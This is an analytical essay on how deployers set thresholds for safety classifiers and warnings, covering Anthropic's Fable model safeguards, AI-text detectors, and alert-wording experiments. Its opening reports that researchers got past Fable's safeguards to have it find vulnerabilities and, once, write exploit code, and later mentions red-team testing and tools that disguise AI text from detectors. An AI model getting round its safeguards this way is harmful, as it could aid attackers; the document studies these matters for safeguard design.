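On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

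Anthropic argues that this was a minor miss because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. It says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work of the kind that the safety margin covers. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion while it was trying to get its models back, but the comparison with other models is good evidence for it.

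The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it announced on 30 June that Fable would return the next day, it admitted that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

The change added false alarms to prevent a kind of miss that Anthropic itself considered unlikely to do harm. That is hard to justify by the harm alone, but Anthropic had lost access to its best models for nearly three weeks because the government noticed one such miss. Anthropic therefore had good reason to flag more than the danger required, like a bank that faces heavy fines for every transaction it fails to report. That miss influenced Anthropic more than the complaints about false alarms, which had been loud since the launch.

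### The August retraining

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gives examples of why it is hard to separate good uses from bad ones in these fields. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and developing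 the blood-pressure drug captopril involved isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) presents the change as a relaxation, while Anthropic's own title presents it as an improvement. The change was probably both. Developers improve a classifier's discrimination with new rules and new training data, and Anthropic says its classifier got better at detecting subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions. But Anthropic's diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the dangerous end, which leaves a smaller safety margin.

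The 85% can't settle how much of each there was. Suppose that the launch classifier flagged every harmful biology request and 95% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio was then about 1.05, so a flag revealed little except that the question was about biology. Cutting the false alarms by 85% brings the 95% down to about 14%. The result depends on how many harmful requests the new classifier still catches:

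| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Likelihood ratio | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 6.7 | 5 in 100 |
| 70% | 14% | 4.9 | 30 in 100 |

Both classifiers are far more informative than the original, and Anthropic could truthfully announce the same 85% for either, but the second misses six times as many harmful requests as the first. Anthropic gives no figure for misses, and "generally" could cover a wide range of miss rates. The most important figure is how often the new classifier misses disguised harmful requests, because the safety margin was partly meant to catch them.

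Some increase in misses was almost unavoidable. A classifier that blocks nearly everything about biology has hardly any misses, and only a perfect one could allow most of those requests without missing any harmful ones. A small increase would be acceptable if it let people ask about their blood tests. The block on dual-use research also still catches requests for the most dangerous help, whether or not the classifier detects the intent behind them.

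In August, Anthropic said the 85% reduction applied to all biology fallbacks, but its later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 800 for elementary and medical questions and 200 for professional research, removing 85% of all fallbacks would leave 150. Removing 85% of only the elementary and medical ones would leave 320, a 68% reduction overall. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the fallbacks were for elementary and medical questions, which is possible because far more people have symptoms to ask about than work on designing molecules.

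Anthropic announced at launch that it planned to narrow the block, so the complaints can't have given it the idea, though they may have affected how quickly it acted. Customers' wishes evidently mattered too, as Anthropic later listed safeguards, along with price and data retention, among the subjects of their feedback. Still, the company began with a block it knew was too broad and then spent weeks working on the detector. Meta, by contrast, first reworded its "Made with AI" label and only later changed which images carried it.

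### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic announced that the cybersecurity classifiers for the next version, Fable 5.1, produced 60% fewer false positives, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* repeated this claim. Later in the announcement, Anthropic describes the figure as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, which counts all blocks, including correct ones.

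Part of the drop came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in software, but it may not write code to exploit them. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifier to block searches for vulnerabilities, but under the new policy the same blocks would be false alarms. Suppose that 30 of every 100 blocks had been for such searches. Allowing the searches removes those 30 blocks even if the classifier gets no better, and the classifier has to avoid only 30 more to reach the 60% drop.

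Narrowing the scope in this way is dilution, but it may be justified. Finding a vulnerability is the first step in repairing it, and Anthropic's tests in June had shown that weaker models could find the ones in Amazon's report. Anyone who wanted that help could get it elsewhere, so the block protected little. This argument is weaker for vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says that models of this class excel at finding vulnerabilities, and an attacker who learns where a flaw is could try to write the exploit by other means.

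The announcement covers misses in more detail than the August one. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test the cyber safeguards, alongside automated tests by the security company Gray Swan, and reports no evidence of a critical bypass. These tests measure how well the safeguards resist determined attempts to get around them, but not how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use, or whether more got through when interventions became less frequent.

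Fable 5.1 still sends several kinds of security work to Opus, including penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the same division. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that need fuller access in either field can apply for Mythos.

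### Verified access for professionals

A classifier that reads only text can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack if both ask the same question. Retraining won't help, because the difference isn't in the text. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic made a similar point about security work. Anthropic said that many of the actions it blocks are part of routine professional testing, and that it is restricting them until it can limit access to people it trusts.

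Anthropic now runs two programmes that vet users. The Cyber Verification Program first gave security specialists access to certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said it would soon add Mythos to the program. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the safeguards for other fields in place.

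Verifying users adds evidence that the classifier doesn't have, which improves discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of the public who ask a certain question about viruses means harm, compared with 1 in 100,000 verified scientists. If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, Anthropic should block the question whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 in 10,000. It should block the public and answer the scientists, even when both ask in the same words. Without verification, it would have to choose one policy for both groups, and the scientists' complaints would be a reason to weaken the block for everyone.

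Another approach is to limit what people can do with the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers benefit from the model's skill at finding flaws without being able to prompt it freely.

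Verification also makes errors. Passing an impostor or a dishonest employee is a miss, and someone who gets unrestricted help could do more harm than someone who gets past a classifier once. When a legitimate researcher can't pass the check, the false alarm lasts for months. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Scientists elsewhere still had to use Opus, however harmless their work.

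The programmes may also change which complaints Anthropic hears. Large laboratories and security firms are best able to explain why a block is wrong, and they are also the most likely to get verified access. Once they have it, they will no longer encounter the public classifier's false alarms. The students, small companies and foreign researchers who still do will have less influence, so Anthropic will be under less pressure to weaken the public block or to make it more accurate.

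## Setting thresholds when false alarms cost attention

A warning prevents harm only if somebody responds, and each false alarm may make people less likely to respond to the next warning. The rule given so far for choosing a threshold leaves out this effect because it compares the harm of intervening with the harm of doing nothing one case at a time. That works for a spam filter, which acts by itself, but a deployer that uses the same rule for warnings may set its threshold too low.

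Imagine a warning system that faces 100 hazards, each of which people can avert if they respond. The deployer can choose between two thresholds:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that trigger a warning | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 900 | 120 |
| Precision | 9.5% | 40% |
| Warnings that people respond to | 30% | 70% |
| Hazards averted | 28.5 | 56 |
| Needless responses | 270 | 84 |

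With the high threshold, the system misses 15 more hazards, but people avert almost twice as many and waste less than a third as much effort. People would avert more hazards with the low threshold only if they responded to over 59% of its warnings (56 ÷ 95).

The conclusion depends on the response rates, which are invented. The students in Manzey's study responded to even fewer alarms when only 10% of alarms were correct and they couldn't check them, but they stopped ignoring alarms once they could check. If people can check a warning quickly, the low threshold may be better.

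### Roulston and Smith's model

The standard rule for weather forecasters is to warn when the probability p of an event is above C/L, where C is the cost of protective action and L is the loss without it. This is the same as the spam filter's rule. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding to an alarm costs $60, while a wolf that eats three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf at any probability above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false. In the fable, the villagers stopped responding when about two in three of his alarms had been false.

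Roulston and Smith add a response rate q, which depends on the warning threshold t:

q = t^s

The exponent s measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If s = 0, everyone responds at any threshold, and the best threshold is still C/L. If s = 1, a threshold of 10% produces a response rate of 10%.

The simplest case shows why the best threshold rises. Let s be 1, let the cost of responding be negligible, and let every forecast probability from 0 to 1 be equally common. Forecasts above t then account for a share 1 − t² of all the expected losses, and people respond to a share t of the warnings, so:

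share of losses averted = t(1 − t²)

People avert the most losses, 38%, when the threshold t is 1/√3, or about 58%. The standard rule would put the threshold close to zero because responding is almost no burden, but then hardly anyone would respond.

Roulston and Smith point out that 58% is close to the 60% threshold that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, used for early warnings of severe weather. But in their more realistic version, where confident forecasts are rare, a 60% threshold is best only if the public is very intolerant of false alarms, and using it instead of C/L reduces total costs by less than 5%. People that intolerant respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can seldom give.

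Raising the threshold helps most when responding costs much less than the loss, confident forecasts are fairly common and people are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. For example, if C/L is 1% and s is 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%. Using that threshold instead of 1% raises the response rate from about 40% to 79% and halves the total cost. If responding costs half as much as the loss, adjusting the threshold for people's intolerance helps very little.

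Nobody knows the value of s, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that how thresholds affect responses is poorly understood. People may copy their neighbours or react only to recent false alarms. The tornado surveys suggest that many people don't know how often their local warnings are wrong, in which case a higher threshold might not change their behaviour much. A deployer can measure response rates by trying different thresholds on different groups of users, which a weather service can't easily do.

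### When a low threshold is better

An automatic block doesn't need anyone to respond, so in the example the low threshold now stops more hazards than the high one, 95 compared with 80. It also causes 780 more false alarms, or 52 for each extra hazard stopped, so it is better if letting a hazard through is more than 52 times as bad as a wrongful block. Letting through help with a pathogen could easily be that bad, so a wide safety margin can make sense for a classifier that blocks but not for one that only warns.

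A catastrophic hazard doesn't automatically justify more warnings. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy is right that a missed wolf does far more harm than a wasted trip, but his warnings don't help the villagers if they stop responding. A low threshold for warnings is better if the severity of the hazard keeps people responding, or if somebody can require them to respond, as airlines do with pilots.

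The low threshold is also better if the worst hazards are hard to detect. Suppose one of the 15 hazards that only the low threshold catches is as bad as 200 ordinary ones. It then averts the equivalent of 88 ordinary hazards on average (30% of 294), compared with 56 for the high threshold.

### Several thresholds and a limit on alarms

A deployer can avoid much of this trade-off by using a different threshold for each action. Add a third, very strict threshold to the example, which catches 50 of the hazards with only 5 false alarms. The system can block those cases, warn about the less certain ones and quietly note the least certain for a reviewer:

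| Action | Hazards | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| Warn | 30 | 115 | 21% |
| Note for review | 15 | 780 | 1.9% |
| Nothing | 5 | – | – |

Warning precision has fallen from 40% to 21% because the system now blocks the most certain cases instead of warning about them. People may therefore respond to a smaller share of warnings. Even if the response rate fell from 70% to 45%, the blocks and warnings would avert 63.5 hazards, more than the 56 that warnings alone averted.

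Setting a minimum precision for each action protects people's attention, but the deployer has to calculate precision from only the cases that receive that action. In this example, precision is 40% across all cases above the warning threshold, including those that receive other actions, but four in five warnings are false. A minimum of 20% would suit a warning if a miss is four times as bad as a needless response. Even if warnings meet that minimum on average, the least certain ones will be correct less often.

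Commercial detectors of AI-written text already offer several levels of certainty. GPTZero labels a document "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives its confidence as low, medium or high. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that the false-alarm rate rose about tenfold when "Mixed" and less confident labels also counted as AI use. An admissions office that treats "Mixed" and less confident labels as accusations too loses the benefit of separate levels.

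A deployer can also limit how many alarms each person receives, for example by showing a user only the two most serious warnings each week. The limit needs to cover all detectors together. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained a detector for each of 23 language models and set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Together the detectors flagged 11.9%. Setting the thresholds for the whole group instead reduced false alarms to about 1%, and the group still caught a median of 99.3% of AI rewrites across the models. However, it missed one in six rewrites from the newest model.

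A limit on warnings is risky when many real hazards occur at once, because it will suppress correct warnings just when people need them. The deployer could exempt the most certain or most dangerous cases.

### Giving no verdict

When the evidence is weak, a system can also decline to give a verdict. In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier that scored texts from 0 to 1 and gave them one of five labels, including "unclear". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists how often each label appeared on a set of difficult texts. The table adds the likelihood ratio for each label:

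| Label | Human texts | AI texts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely AI-generated | 5% | 2% | 0.4 |
| Unlikely | 15% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Unclear | 50% | 34% | 0.68 |
| Possibly | 21% | 28% | 1.3 |
| Likely | 9% | 26% | 2.9 |

OpenAI's classifier labeled a text "likely" AI-generated only if it scored above 0.98, a threshold OpenAI chose to keep false alarms low. Even so, it gave this label to 9% of human texts and missed 74% of AI texts. The "unlikely" and "unclear" labels were practically equivalent, so the classifier should have given no verdict on texts in either group. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). That was a better response than raising the threshold further, since the classifier was already missing most AI texts.

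Turnitin, whose software checks student work for plagiarism, added an AI detector in 2023. The detector classifies each sentence and reports the percentage it labels AI-written. Within seven weeks, false alarms had become a main concern among instructors and administrators. Turnitin (2023) ran 800,000 papers written before ChatGPT through the detector and found more false alarms among scores below 20% than among higher scores. It considered hiding the low scores, but educators did not want to lose information, so it kept them and added an asterisk. It also raised the minimum paper length from 150 to 300 words.

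The company later hid the low scores after all. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* says that scores from 1% to 19% now appear as an asterisk, with no number or highlighted sentences, although reports from before 8 July 2024 may still show the number. A score of 0% is displayed differently, so the asterisk marks a range in which the report gives no verdict. But it also hides correct detections. If a chatbot wrote only the conclusion of an essay and the detector correctly flags that 15% of the text, the instructor will see an asterisk and no sign of which sentences were flagged.

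Withholding verdicts on low scores also makes the detector's errors look rarer. Turnitin aims for a false-alarm rate below 1% among documents with scores above 20%, so that figure leaves out mistakes at lower scores. A deployer that withholds verdicts should publish how often it does so.

In 2023, Turnitin found that 54% of the sentences its detector wrongly highlighted were right next to genuine AI writing. In October 2026, it updated its English model to be more accurate where human and AI text meet. In August 2026, however, it made the report less specific by dropping the separate category for AI text that another tool had paraphrased and labeling all AI text "AI-generated".

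### Different texts need different thresholds

Turnitin gives no verdict on texts under 300 words, whatever their score. Janga and Zhan (2026) show in *How Short Is Too Short?* that length matters because many detectors average a score over tokens (words or parts of words), and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If human writing has the same average score at every length, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of long human texts will flag 5% of those half as long and 12% of those a quarter as long.

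Janga and Zhan tested how a threshold chosen at one text length performs at another, using Binoculars, an AI-text detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. A threshold chosen on 200-token passages, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, wrongly flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. For a simpler detector, the rate fell to 1% because short human texts scored lower on average. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the false-alarm rate at 5% on average for both detectors.

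But correcting the false-alarm rate did not make short texts easier to judge. At 10 tokens, Binoculars caught only about 11% of AI-written passages, compared with 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore have the system report insufficient evidence when a detector catches less than a minimum share of AI-written passages at a given length. If that minimum is 50%, only Binoculars can be used to classify text, and only at 200 tokens, the longest length they tested.

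The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of text. At 50 tokens, one of their detectors wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages but 0.8% of news passages with the same threshold. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate but found a higher rate on real web pages. For this reason, *IdeaLens* (2026) remeasures the rate on each new collection of human writing.

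Sometimes no threshold works well. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on research abstracts. At any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, it flagged about 80% of abstracts that AI had only polished. When another tool disguised text that AI had rewritten, detectors caught less than 4% of it. Honest authors who follow a policy allowing AI editing are then more likely to be accused than people who set out to deceive. Evidence of how someone wrote a text, such as the replay of a student's drafting that Turnitin sells as a separate product, may be more useful.

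Some universities have switched off their AI detectors. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English. Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026) gives false alarms as one of its reasons. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes the Washington State memo's estimate that almost 1,485 of the 148,547 assessments checked in one term were probably false alarms. The estimate assumes that every assessment was human-written and that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them. A third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" findings because the detector was the only evidence.

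Switching the detector off prevents these accusations, but instructors may still act on their own suspicions. According to the same memo, even experts can wrongly flag 4% or more of human writing. False alarms don't explain every cancellation. Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*, links Newcastle's and Westminster's decisions to drop Turnitin's services with wider questions about how the company is adapting to AI.

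### When the base rate changes

The same threshold can produce very different precision from one year to the next. Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators* gives the share of English submissions that the company's detector judged to be at least 80% AI-written. It rose from 3.3% in mid-2023 to 14.8% between October 2025 and February 2026. Part of the rise may come from changes to the detector, but the two figures can serve as rough base rates. The table adds a class where hardly anyone uses AI, and assumes that a detector catches 90% of AI papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones:

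| Base rate | Correct flags per 100,000 papers | False alarms per 100,000 papers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 3.3% | 2,970 | 967 | 75% |
| 14.8% | 13,320 | 852 | 94% |

A university rarely knows how many of its students use AI, so an instructor who sees a flag can't tell how likely it is to be correct. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* reports a calculation by Bassett and colleagues (2026) in which the same two error rates give a precision from below 50% to above 95%, depending on how many students use AI.

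The number of wrongly flagged students barely changes as more students use AI, so a university that counts complaints won't notice that its flags have become much more reliable. Conversely, if the detector deters students from using AI, a larger share of the remaining flags will be false, and the university may abandon the detector for that reason.

### Finding the misses

Complaints don't reveal misses, so a deployer that raises a threshold has to look for them. One way is to review a random sample of unflagged cases. This works well when harm is common but badly when it is rare. The chatbot in the first worked case missed 5 harmful requests among almost 995,000 unflagged ones, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 requests to find one miss.

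Reviewers can find more hazards by concentrating on cases just below the warning threshold. In the example with three thresholds, 15 of the 795 cases noted for review are hazards. If reviewers read a random fifth of these cases and find three hazards, they can estimate that there are about 15 in total. They should still sample some low-scoring cases, because the detector may give a well-disguised harmful request a very low score.

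Reviewers also need a way to recognise a miss. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* could not estimate misses among real applicants because nobody knew who had used AI. Planted test cases avoid this problem because the tester knows the correct answer.

Nakajima and Mizuno used planted cases to test Pangram, which a leading AI conference used to screen submissions in 2026. They had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT, then sent Pangram 400 rewrites from each model and 5,000 human-written abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer Meta model. A journal that judged Pangram by complaints would have received almost none and concluded that it worked very well.

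Planted cases can reveal only the kinds of misses that the tester included. All these rewrites were made by having a model summarise an abstract and then expand the summary, and many authors use AI differently. The results also go out of date quickly. Pangram retired the tested version within weeks, and a detector can fail when a new model appears. Updating the detector may not be enough, because the detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on OpenAI's three newest models caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by the much older GPT-4. Testers therefore need to keep the old cases and add new ones.

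Before changing a threshold or a detector, a deployer should run the old and new versions on the same cases and publish both error rates for each. With 400 planted cases, it can measure a miss rate of 20% to within about four percentage points, enough to reveal most serious losses of protection. Turnitin already measures false alarms by testing every release on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT, and it openly accepts some misses to keep false alarms low. For misses, it gives only an example, in which a document with a score of 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. It could also publish a miss rate by testing each release on a few hundred papers written by the latest models.

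## Wording and grading alerts so that they stay informative

Once a deployer has chosen its thresholds, it still has to decide what to tell people when an alert fires. Many alerts use words such as "may" or "potentially". The label "may be harmful" is true of a video with a 1% chance of being harmful and of one with a 90% chance, so viewers can't tell from it how likely the harm is. From a label such as "About 3 in 10 videos like this are harmful", viewers learn both that the harm is uncertain and how likely it is.

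The label "may be harmful", like "AI info", is hard to prove wrong. A stated probability of harm, such as "3 in 10", can be checked against a few hundred labelled videos. If reviewers find that only 5 in 100 are harmful, the deployer has overstated the danger. A single harmless video doesn't disprove the probability, so stating it protects the deployer from the charge that each such video was a false accusation, without making the alert vaguer. It also lets outsiders check the detector's record, which a deployer may not want.

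### A probability or a recommendation

Public warnings often tell people what to do without giving the probability. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) used a laboratory game with 240 students to compare warnings that give the probability with warnings that only give advice. In each of 100 rounds, a student could either pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for half of the students and 25 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%.

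Each half had four groups of 30. One group saw the probability of a loss in that round, another saw only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The recommendation followed the standard cost-loss rule, which is to pay when the probability is above 75% (or above 25% if protection cost 25 tokens). After every round, all the students learned whether the loss had occurred.

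Students without a forecast do best by making the same choice every time. Paying 75 tokens to avoid an average loss of 50 is a bad deal, while paying 25 is a good one. This choice is the default action, and a forecast is useful only when it gives people a reason to depart from it. The table shows how often students chose the better action:

| What students saw | Default was better, cost 75 | Default was better, cost 25 | Departing was better, cost 75 | Departing was better, cost 25 |
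|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 70% | 22% | 28% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 87% | 62% | 68% |
| Probability | 81% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Both | 83% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

A recommendation alone worked best when the default was already right, perhaps because students didn't have to do any arithmetic. But when students needed to depart from the default, they ignored the recommendation about a third of the time, and a probability was much more persuasive. Students who saw both did nearly as well as the best group in each situation.

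Bolton and Katok attribute the weakness of recommendations given without probabilities partly to a larger cry-wolf effect. They counted a forecast as a false alarm whenever the action it supported turned out to be wrong, so their count includes some misses. In their model, each earlier error lowered the odds of departing from the default by about 5% among students who could see probabilities and about 9% among those who saw only recommendations. Errors did not make students less likely to follow forecasts that supported the default. Students who lost trust in the forecasts apparently went back to what they would have done without them.

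Bolton and Katok found that explaining how a forecaster arrived at a recommendation did not significantly increase compliance. In their test with another 118 students, some read that the advice compared the cost of protection with the expected loss. This explanation weakened the cry-wolf effect somewhat, but less than a probability did, and it had no added benefit for students who also received a probability.

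Probabilities had little advantage over recommendations when forecasts rarely called for departing from the default. If every probability from 0 to 1 was equally common, only a quarter of rounds called for departing from it, and students chose the better action in about 82% of all rounds with probabilities, 81% with recommendations and 84% with both. Probabilities matter most for alerts that ask people to do something unusual, as most warnings do.

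### Salting the roads

A deployer could also try to regain people's trust by raising the threshold so that fewer alerts are false. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) compared this remedy with adding a probability. The details are in LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). The analysis covered 354 students, who played managers deciding whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

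Most of the students received advice from a computer program, which recommended salting above a threshold that differed between groups. There were 18 freezing nights, so the misses follow from LeClerc's counts:

| Threshold | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Share of advice that was false | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
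| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

LeClerc judged each decision by its expected cost, which doesn't depend on a student's luck. Students with no advice had an average expected cost of $1,084 a night, and following the 20% advice every time would have cost $920. Students who received that advice averaged $1,050. Raising the threshold to 30% lowered the average to $1,033, a difference small enough to be chance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability of frost lowered it to $991. Adding the probability also increased compliance, but raising the threshold did not.

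This experiment is good evidence for adding a probability but a weak test of whether reducing false alarms helps. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% reduced the false share of the advice only from 64% to 60%, a change few people would notice. The experiment can't show what would happen if a better detector cut the false share to 20%. Reviewers disagree about whether LeClerc and Joslyn found a cry-wolf effect because very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction made no clear difference.

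Students reported more trust in advice with fewer false alarms, even when they did not follow it more often or make better decisions. Students who saw probabilities along with the 40% advice gave the highest average trust rating, although that advice missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A deployer that judges its warnings by how much users say they trust them could therefore raise its threshold too far.

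Probabilities work less well when the chance of harm is low but still high enough to justify action. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, explicit advice generally did little good by itself, but it helped prompt precautions at low probabilities. A 20% chance of frost may sound like a reason to do nothing, even when salting the roads is the cheaper choice. For a rare but very harmful event, people probably need both the number and a recommendation.

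Neither experiment tested content labels or chatbots. The students received accurate probabilities, knew the consequences of each error and soon saw the outcome. Someone scrolling past a labelled photograph may never learn whether AI generated it, and may only have to decide whether to believe it. Chatbot users already know whether they mean harm, so they learn little about their own case from the probability that a refused request was harmful. The results apply most directly to people who must act on an alert about somebody else, such as an instructor reading an AI-detection report or an employee looking at a suspicious email.

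### What coarse wording loses

Deployers often sort cases into a few verbal categories instead of giving a probability. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much information this loses. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers of the chances of political events, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and checked how much less accurate it became. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

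They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Suppose somebody gives a 98% chance to an event that then happens. The squared error is 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83% raises it to about 0.028, roughly 70 times as much. Across the tournament, rounding increased the average error by these amounts:

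| Number of equal categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters (the top 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 5.9% | 236% |
| 2 | 31% | 15% | 562% |

The figures for superforecasters are so high partly because their errors were tiny to begin with and a few questions pull up the average. Their median increase in error with three categories was 55%, but the best forecasters still lost by far the most accuracy. Similarly, reducing a detector's scores to "low", "medium" and "high" should lose a lot of information if the detector is accurate, but little if it can barely separate harmful cases from harmless ones. A deployer that improves its detector should therefore consider adding levels to its alerts.

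Words can convey most of the information in a numerical forecast if there are enough of them and everybody knows what they mean. Replacing numbers with the seven-step scale recommended for American intelligence analysts, which has narrower categories at the extremes, increased the average error by only 0.7% across all forecasters. But this calculation assumes that readers convert each phrase back into the right number. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

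From 2003 to 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security warned the whole public about terrorism with a vague scale, a colour code that ran from green to red. A colour gives neither a probability nor an instruction, so a family that learned the level had risen from yellow to orange couldn't tell whether an attack had become twice or ten times as likely, or whether to cancel a trip. If the level then stayed at orange for months, the warning no longer helped people distinguish more dangerous days from less dangerous ones.

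### Severity levels in hospitals

Hospitals have tried grading alerts by how bad the harm would be. When a doctor orders two medicines that can be dangerous together, the ordering software shows a warning. If the same warning appears for combinations that can kill and those that only call for an extra blood test, the doctor may start to dismiss it. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, examined past hospital records and found that clinicians complied with alerts more often when the software graded them by severity. The study did not assign clinicians at random, so other differences may explain part of the result.

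Grading alerts by severity doesn't always have much effect. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a study of electronic prescribing in which an alert's severity made little difference to whether clinicians accepted it. Clinicians were especially likely to override an alert if the patient had taken the medicine before.

Overriding a drug interaction alert can be sensible. A severity level describes how much harm a combination could do, but not how likely the harm is for a particular patient. If the patient has already taken both medicines together without trouble, the doctor has evidence that the software may not take into account. If an interaction would be 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary change of prescription, changing the prescription is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above about 2%. When an alert gives only the severity, the doctor has to guess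 whether this patient's risk is 0.1% or 10%.

The distinction between the severity of a harm and its likelihood also applies to AI systems. When a classifier flags a question about nerve agents, the potential harm is severe, but the person asking is probably a student or a novelist. Calling the request "high risk" confuses severity with likelihood, and the user may take it as an accusation.

### Chrome's certificate warning

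Google's redesign of Chrome's certificate warning shows that people may obey a warning more often without understanding it better. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to make the warning clearer and, if that failed, to at least get more people to obey it. They wanted users to understand that the threat came from someone on the network and not from the website, that only data on that website was at risk, and that a false alarm was less likely on a well-run site such as a bank's.

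The old warning stated that an untrusted "entity" had issued the server's certificate. The new one avoided technical terms and read, in part, "Attackers might be trying to steal your information". Felt and colleagues showed the new text, the old text and the warnings of three other browsers to people in online surveys and collected 7,537 responses.

The new text helped a little. When asked whether ignoring the warning might let malware onto their computer or let a hacker read their email, 49% of people who read the new text correctly chose the hacker, up from 38% with Chrome's old text. But random guessing between the two answers would average 50%. Most people overestimated how much of their data was at risk, whichever text they read. Respondents rated an attack as more likely when the warning appeared on a banking site than on a film site, but the new text made no difference to this.

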